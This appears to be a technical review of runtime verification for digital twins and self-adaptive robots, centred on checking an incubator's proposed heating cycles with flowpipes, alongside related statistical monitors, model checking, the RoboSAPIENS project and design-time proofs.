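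Woodcock and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Ten thousand co-simulations may be too slow for a complex machine, even in parallel, so they suggest faster approximate models. Engineers still have to measure the noise on the real vehicle, so the method reduces the need for physical experiments but doesn't eliminate it. The simulations also hold each error constant between control decisions, whereas real noise can affect the vehicle at any moment.

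The method also assumes that violations are possible and that their severity can be expressed as a number. If the vehicle stays within the limit whatever the noise, there are no violations to tolerate. To measure severity, they suggest Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for properties of quantities that vary over time. It can give a margin as well as a yes or no. In the earlier example, where the vehicle reached 0.13 metres against a limit of 0.1, the margin is −0.03. They planned a framework that would generate a monitor from a user's description of the violations they can tolerate.

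### Uncertainty in both twins

The vehicle study gives the sensors and actuators random errors but treats the equations as exact. *Quantifying and combining uncertainty for improving the behavior of Digital Twin Systems* (Deantoni, Muñoz, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) also includes uncertainty in the model, using the incubator as its test case. It represents each temperature as a value with a standard deviation. This deviation stays at about 0.2 °C for the average of two sensors, but for the model it grows as errors accumulate, reaching 2.52 °C after 2,500 seconds without correction.

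They say an error of about 5 °C may be acceptable for choosing the incubator's power supply but not for hatching eggs. They therefore require an explicit limit on uncertainty for each use, above which nobody should rely on the model. When the uncertainty approaches this limit, the system resets the model's temperature to a weighted average of the measured and predicted temperatures, with more weight on the less uncertain one.

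Averaging could hide a real fault, so Deantoni and colleagues first check whether the two temperatures are consistent. Each temperature gets an interval of two standard deviations on either side, and the basic test checks whether the intervals overlap. With standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 °C, the temperatures can differ by up to 1 °C and still pass. A very uncertain model would pass against almost any reading, so the limit on uncertainty is also necessary.

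Deantoni and colleagues ran 100 simulated incubations of 2,500 seconds each and measured the error in the temperature whenever the controller switched the heater. The mean error was −0.06 °C with the sensors alone (standard deviation 0.22), −0.22 °C with the model alone (0.28), and 0.01 °C with the two combined (0.16). In another simulation, the box lost most of its insulation after 600 seconds, as if someone had opened the lid. The consistency check detected this within a few control cycles and turned the heater off. A conventional controller with no anomaly check kept heating until the run ended about half an hour later. As in the vehicle study, most of the data were synthetic, and Deantoni and colleagues acknowledge that the initial uncertainties can be hard to determine.

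### Tests on robots and a simulated truck

Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues at Aarhus tested a simpler kind of tolerance on a small, physical wheeled robot in *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024). They set a maximum difference between the robot's intended and actual speeds, and drove it over a yoga mat with objects underneath. When the difference was too large, the twin increased the commanded speed, which helped the robot over bumps where it had previously got stuck. The mean squared difference between the two speeds fell by about 41 per cent, from 0.0017 to 0.0010. The researchers also designed monitors for braking distance and faulty distance readings but did not test them in this experiment.

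Betzer and colleagues ran into the bias problem in their own setup. A common method of estimating the robot's position relies partly on wheel rotation, and it reported movement when the wheels were spinning but the robot was standing still. In a monitor using that method, the estimated speed would have been close to the expected one. They switched to a method that uses only the robot's laser scanner.

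In a follow-up, *A Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Analysis and Mitigation for Autonomous Robots*, Boudjadar and Frasheri (2025) had the twin reconstruct missing scanner data and estimate the true speed. They report that it dealt with 70 per cent of the disturbances in time. The robot takes readings every 0.2 seconds. The twin usually responded within that time but sometimes took 0.25 seconds, so some corrections came late. The vehicle study lists this processing delay but does not simulate it.

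Delay was also the main problem in a twin of a self-driving truck. Gunasekaran and Haverkort (2025), in *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical & Statistical Model Checking*, checked the messages between the twin's components with classical model checking, which is exhaustive, and statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from sampled runs. The twin could not deadlock, but it failed the classical check on all five timing properties. The delay between steering outputs could reach about 1.4 seconds, which may explain why the simulated truck hit an obstacle.

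The two methods gave opposite results for one of the timing properties. Classical checking rejected it, while sampling put its probability at 0.998 or higher. Gunasekaran and Haverkort attribute this to the delays, because the classical model used averages and the statistical one used the recorded distributions. They consider the statistical result more likely to be correct. But the results could differ even with identical delays, since classical checking rejects a property if a single possible run breaks it, and a property with a probability of 0.998 can still fail in some runs. Their analysis covers only the virtual truck and not its connection to a real one.

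The number of runs limits what sampling can establish. Gunasekaran and Haverkort used 100 runs for their probability estimates, and several properties had an estimated probability of at least 0.964, the 95 per cent confidence bound when all 100 runs succeed. By the same calculation, 10,000 successful runs would support a bound of about 0.9996. That may be enough for a vehicle that occasionally strays from its row. Ruling out every violation requires methods that follow whole ranges of values at once.

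## Verifying a change proposed by the twin

Wright and colleagues use such a method to check new settings that a twin has chosen for its machine, before anyone has seen how the machine behaves with them. Earlier work on self-adapting machines mostly looked at changes to their software or architecture. Wright and colleagues say that none of it formally verified the temperatures, speeds and other continuous quantities that the software controls. Their machine is the incubator, which the 2023 paper later proposed as a benchmark.

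### The incubator and its control loop

The incubator is a styrofoam box with an electric heat-bed, a fan that mixes the air, two temperature sensors inside and a third outside. Gomes and colleagues explain that it is for fermenting tempeh, a soybean cake that needs about 37 °C for one or two days. The controller in the 2022 study does not use the sensor readings. It turns the heater on for a fixed number of sampling intervals, then off for another fixed number, and repeats. With 10 intervals on and 30 off, at about three seconds each, the heater runs for about 30 seconds in every two minutes. The twin controls the temperature by changing these two numbers.

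Two equations describe the temperatures of the heat-bed, TH, and of the air in the box, TA:

- TH changes at the rate (c V I − GH (TH − TA)) / CH
- TA changes at the rate (GH (TH − TA) − GB (TA − TR)) / CA

V and I are the heater's voltage and current, c is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, and TR is the room temperature. GH and GB measure how easily heat passes from the bed to the air and from the air to the room. CH and CA are the amounts of heat needed to warm the bed and the air by one degree. Opening the lid increases GB about tenfold.

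*The Incubator Case Study for Digital Twin Engineering* (Feng, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compares this model, which has four free parameters, with a simpler one that has two. The four-parameter model better predicted the thermal inertia of the heat-bed, which keeps warming the air after the heater switches off.

In *Integration of the MAPE-K Loop in Digital Twins*, Feng, Gomes and colleagues (2022) then gave the incubator a way to adapt when someone opens the lid. Woodcock did not co-write either paper. MAPE-K is a common design for self-adapting software and stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge. The loop monitors the incubator with a Kalman filter, which estimates both temperatures by combining the model's predictions with sensor readings. If the estimate stays too far from the readings for a set time, the loop treats this as an anomaly. Feng and colleagues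 assume that only the lid can change, so the analysis step just gathers more data. To plan, the loop runs repeated simulations to recalibrate the model against the new data. It then tries different heating cycles on the updated model, picks the best one and sends it to the controller.

The two accounts of this loop differ slightly on which parameters are recalibrated. Wright and colleagues list CA and GH, while Feng and colleagues list CA and GB. Opening the lid changes GB, so GH in the later account may be a slip, but anyone repeating the work would need to know which is correct.

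### From fitted parameters to a verdict

A heating cycle can be the best one according to the recalibrated model and still be dangerous, because no fit is exact. Wright and colleagues therefore build a second model that has ranges in place of single values. A program called Flow* computes its flowpipe, a region that is certain to contain every trajectory the ranges allow. The check has seven steps:

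1. Take the twin's temperatures at the start of the data-gathering period and the recalibrated parameters, and widen each into an interval.
2. Compute the flowpipe under the old heating cycle, which was still running during that period.
3. Measure how far the readings lie outside the flowpipe, and how wide the flowpipe is at the end of the period.
4. Adjust the intervals to reduce both figures, with much more weight on the readings outside.
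5. When the flowpipe encloses every reading, use its range of temperatures at the end of the period as the new starting range.
6. Compute a second flowpipe from there under the proposed cycle.
7. Check the safety properties on the second flowpipe.

Wright and colleagues call the search for suitable intervals uncertainty calibration. It minimises

K × total distance outside + final width

where K is a large number. Suppose the flowpipe puts the air between 40.8 and 41.1 °C when the sensor reads 41.3 °C. The reading is 0.2 outside the interval. If K is 100, this adds 20 to the total. Widening the interval by 0.2 on both sides removes the 20 and adds only about 0.4, so the search widens it. The width term stops the search from enclosing the readings with absurdly wide intervals, which would make the second flowpipe useless.

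The safety properties are in Signal Temporal Logic. Its operator G[a,b] means "at every moment between a and b seconds from now", and F[a,b] means "at some moment" in that period. Wright and colleagues began with two properties and added the third after the experiment:

- **Target range:** F[0,1000] G[0,100] (36 ≤ TA ≤ 46). Within 1,000 seconds, the air enters the range from 36 to 46 °C and stays there for at least 100 seconds.
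- **Air limit:** G[0,1000] (TA ≤ 60). The air does not exceed 60 °C in the next 1,000 seconds.
- **Heater limit:** G[0,1000] (TH ≤ 70). The heat-bed does not exceed 70 °C in the next 1,000 seconds.

The first property is slightly weaker than a requirement that the temperature stabilise, which is how Wright and colleagues describe it. Air that spent 100 seconds in the target range and then rose to 59 °C would satisfy both the target-range requirement and the air limit.

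Each check returns true, false or unknown. If the flowpipe never goes above 59.8 °C, the air limit is true for every trajectory. If at some moment the whole flowpipe lies between 60.3 and 60.9 °C, the limit is false for every trajectory. If the flowpipe's highest range is 59.8 to 60.4 °C, the answer is unknown. Every trajectory may still stay within the limit in that case, because a flowpipe can be wider than the set of trajectories inside it.

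### Opening and closing the lid

The loop had a target temperature of 41 °C and gathered data for 12 seconds after each anomaly. Wright and colleagues simulated someone opening the lid at 500 seconds and closing it at 1,500.

After the lid opened, the loop switched to maximum power. The target-range property was true, so the new cycle could keep the air warm enough even with the lid open. After the lid closed, both original properties were false. The air would return to the target range eventually, but not within the time allowed. More seriously, it would exceed 60 °C on the way.

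The overheating came from heat stored in the bed. In a steady state, the air gains heat from the bed as fast as it loses heat to the room, so GH (TH − TA) = GB (TA − TR). In the simulation, GH is about 2.32, and GB is about 0.77 with the lid closed and 7.7 with it open. If the room is at 21 °C and the lid is closed, a bed at about 48 °C keeps the air at 41 °C. With the lid open, the bed has to be at about 86 °C to keep the air at even 36 °C. If the lid then closes and the bed and air share their heat without losing any, both reach about 65 °C, so switching the heater off at that point is too late to prevent overheating.

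This is why Wright and colleagues added the heater limit. By the same calculation, a bed at 70 °C would warm the air to only about 56 °C. The heater limit was violated after both anomalies, so the check could have warned of the danger soon after the lid opened, almost 1,000 seconds before the lid closed. But they thought of this limit only after seeing the air overheat. The method checks the properties people give it, so someone still has to work out which properties matter.

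They also repaired the loop by having it reject heating cycles that would take the bed above a threshold, for example 60 °C. The repaired loop met all three properties after both anomalies, except that it could not reach the target range while the lid was open. According to the equations, a bed at 60 °C can keep the air in the open box at only about 30 °C, and even a bed at 70 °C can keep it at only about 32 °C. No heating cycle can satisfy both the target range and the heater limit with the lid open, so Wright and colleagues reasonably give priority to the heater limit.

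The verified loop can run in two modes. In monitoring mode, the loop applies the new cycle and reports the verdicts, which can alert a supervisor or reveal a flaw in the loop's design. In enforcing mode, a violation blocks the new cycle and triggers a safe shutdown, in this case by turning off the heater. Wright and colleagues consider enforcement necessary for overall safety, but recommend monitoring where enforcement is impractical. To provide a guarantee, the loop would have to block the cycle on an unknown verdict too.

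### What the verdict guarantees

A verdict of true means that the property holds for every starting temperature and parameter value in the ranges, if the equations are right and the parameters stay constant. The experiment only partly tests these conditions.

Wright and colleagues used another numerical model of the incubator in place of the physical twin. Both twins started with the same values for the same four parameters, so the experiment tested how the loop handles a changed parameter but not how it handles wrong equations. They had compared the simulated lid opening with the real box, which partly addresses this gap. A box full of tempeh would be a harder test because the two equations have no term for the heat the fungus produces. Gomes and colleagues note that the fungus produces this heat after about 20 hours and can warm the tempeh to as much as 7 °C above its surroundings.

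The data record is also very short. At the real incubator's sampling rate, 12 seconds gives about four readings, from which the method has to predict the next 1,000 seconds. Intervals that enclose four readings may not contain the true parameters. In *Safe Temperature Regulation*, Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues fitted the same equations to a run of the real incubator and found two quite different sets of parameters that both fitted well. They also note that no sensor measures the heat-bed's temperature. A Kalman filter estimates it using the model, so on the real machine half of the data for uncertainty calibration would depend on the model under test.

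The lid can also move again. The ranges describe parameters that are unknown but fixed, so the flowpipe computed after the lid opens covers only the case where the lid stays open. If the lid closes, the verdict no longer applies, and the loop needs time to detect the change, gather data and compute a new verdict. Flow* can handle parameters that vary over time, but Wright and colleagues say this leads to much greater uncertainty. Letting GB vary between its open and closed values would cover any movement of the lid, but would probably also produce many more unknown verdicts.

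Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions are only as good as the twin and the sampled data. To make the results more cautious, they suggest calibrating against several sensors in different parts of the box, so that the intervals cover the differences between them. Processing delays can make the twin and the machine look different when they are only out of sync, which could cause too many false alarms, so Wright and colleagues propose similarity measures that allow for time shifts. The amount of computation was not a problem for the incubator, but it would be for a more complex machine. They suggest computing flowpipes in advance and leaving only the property check, which takes less computation, to be done during operation.

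### Worst cases and frequencies

Wright and colleagues present their flowpipe method as an alternative to the statistical monitor from the vehicle study. The monitor assesses violations that have already happened, while the flowpipe method predicts whether a violation is possible and needs only ranges, not probabilities.

Random sampling can miss rare combinations. Suppose the incubator overheats only when two independent parameters are both in the top one per cent of their ranges. Ten thousand random simulations would have more than a one in three chance of missing this case, whereas a flowpipe has to include it.

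The vehicle's noise is a problem for the flowpipe method, though, because normally distributed errors can be any size, so no limit on the vehicle's position could hold for every trajectory. An engineer could ignore errors beyond four standard deviations, but the guarantee would then not cover the moments when a sensor exceeds that limit. At ten readings a second, each sensor would do so about once every 26 minutes.

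The worst-case method therefore seems better for deciding whether to allow a change when a single violation could ruin the contents of the box. The statistical method is better when occasional small violations are acceptable and the engineer wants to know how often they occur, or which component to improve.

### RoboSAPIENS

RoboSAPIENS, a European project that Larsen leads, aims to make this kind of check a standard part of self-adapting robots. It runs from January 2024 to December 2026, according to AIODP's *RoboSAPIENS EU*. RoboStar, the robotics software group at York, lists Cavalcanti and Woodcock as the York investigators. York's work includes modelling and verifying the project's architecture and case studies.

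The project adds a step called "Legitimate" between planning and execution, which turns MAPE-K into MAPLE-K. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that Woodcock co-wrote, explains that this step verifies and validates the safety of a plan before the robot carries it out. The incubator's enforcing mode already made this check for one box.

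CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the work up to June 2025, describes a second safeguard, a trustworthiness checker placed directly at the robot's controls. It tests during operation whether the assumptions behind the verification still hold. This only partly addresses the problem of the moving lid, because a checker could detect that someone had closed the lid but could not remove the heat already in the bed. The box would still need something like the heater limit to stay safe until the loop could respond.

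RoboSAPIENS also uses deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, to measure and reduce uncertainty when a robot analyses its surroundings and forms a new plan. A neural network that proposes plans need not make the Legitimate step much harder. The flowpipe check, for example, does not depend on how the loop found the heating cycle. Verification is harder if the network also supplies the model that predicts what the plan will do, because the check then relies on a model learned from limited data. The deliverables listed in CORDIS's *Robotic Safe Adaptation In unprecedented Situations* include an initial uncertainty estimator for a program that predicts a ship's motion.

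Many of the results published by 2026 support the Legitimate step without being a version of it:

- *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) uses digital twins to recognise unfamiliar situations, with two industrial case studies.
- *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) generates altered routes that ought to make a ship adapt, to test whether it selects and verifies a suitable change.
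- *UAMTERS* (2026) introduces deliberate faults into robot software to find out how many of them a set of tests detects.
- *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) combines language models with human judgement to identify sources of uncertainty in four of the project's robots.

Betzer and colleagues come closer to verifying a proposed change. Their robot computes a command but waits for the twin's monitors to approve it. If the monitors reject the command, the robot reads its sensors again and computes another. This method checks one command at a time and does not predict the long-term effect of a new configuration.

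*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (2026), by Yan, Foster and colleagues at York, addresses the recertification problem. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. The York tools translate requirements in restricted English into formal statements, check them against a model of the control software, and add the results to the argument. If the software changes but the requirements do not, the tools can update the argument fully automatically, so a Legitimate step could use them to block unsafe changes and document safe ones. One case study is a robot that adapts when it finds a new type of screw. Woodcock is not an author of the paper.

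The project's industrial case studies are still at an early stage. Fraunhofer IFF (2026), a German research institute, announced in January that its study of robots working with people was available, calling this the project's first important milestone. Sartaj and colleagues still list verifying adaptive behaviour under uncertainty as an open challenge. They also ask how a robot should balance conflicting requirements while it is running, as the incubator had to when its lid was open.

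### Proofs made before operation

In work funded by RoboSAPIENS, Isasa and colleagues use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove a temperature controller for the incubator safe once, at design time. The proof covers unlimited time and leaves the parameters as symbols, so it applies to any heater and box that satisfy its assumptions. A flowpipe needs numerical values for the parameters and covers a limited period.

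Their controller has no safe fallback, because the air must not get too cold either. Turning off the heater, which is the safe shutdown in Wright and colleagues' study, could let the air fall below its lower limit. The controller instead may turn the heater on only if the heat-bed is at or below an upper bound, and off only if the bed is at or above a lower bound. The air stops warming when it loses heat to the room as fast as it gains heat from the bed, so limiting the bed's temperature also limits the air's. The upper bound allows for the heat the bed could gain before the controller's next decision.

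The proof shows that if the temperatures start in a safe condition, every control cycle preserves that condition. Constructing the proof revealed assumptions that Isasa and colleagues had made without noticing, such as a minimum heater power.

They tested the controller on the real incubator, with a permitted range of only 1.25 °C. The air temperature stayed within the range with both fitted parameter sets, and also when they nearly doubled the value for the air's heat capacity, which does not affect the bounds. It left the range when they set the heat loss to the room 50 per cent too high.

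Opening the lid also changes heat loss, by far more than 50 per cent. With the calibrated values and a room at 21 °C, a tenfold increase in heat loss would raise the minimum heater power the proof requires to about 27 watts. The heater supplies about 19, so the proof would no longer apply. Isasa and colleagues say that their proof makes safety checks during operation no longer strictly necessary, though they could add a margin. That is true while the proof's assumptions hold, but an incubator with a lid would still need something to check those assumptions.

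Huang, Varshney and Willcox verify the digital twin itself. They use the Temporal Logic of Actions to specify which steps the twin may take, and check its finite state machine against this specification. Huang and Willcox argue that twins need special treatment because they combine sensors, communication channels and predictive models, and have to stay synchronised with a physical system. For the incubator, such a proof could establish that no new heating cycle reaches the controller before the flowpipe check has finished, but not how hot the air gets.
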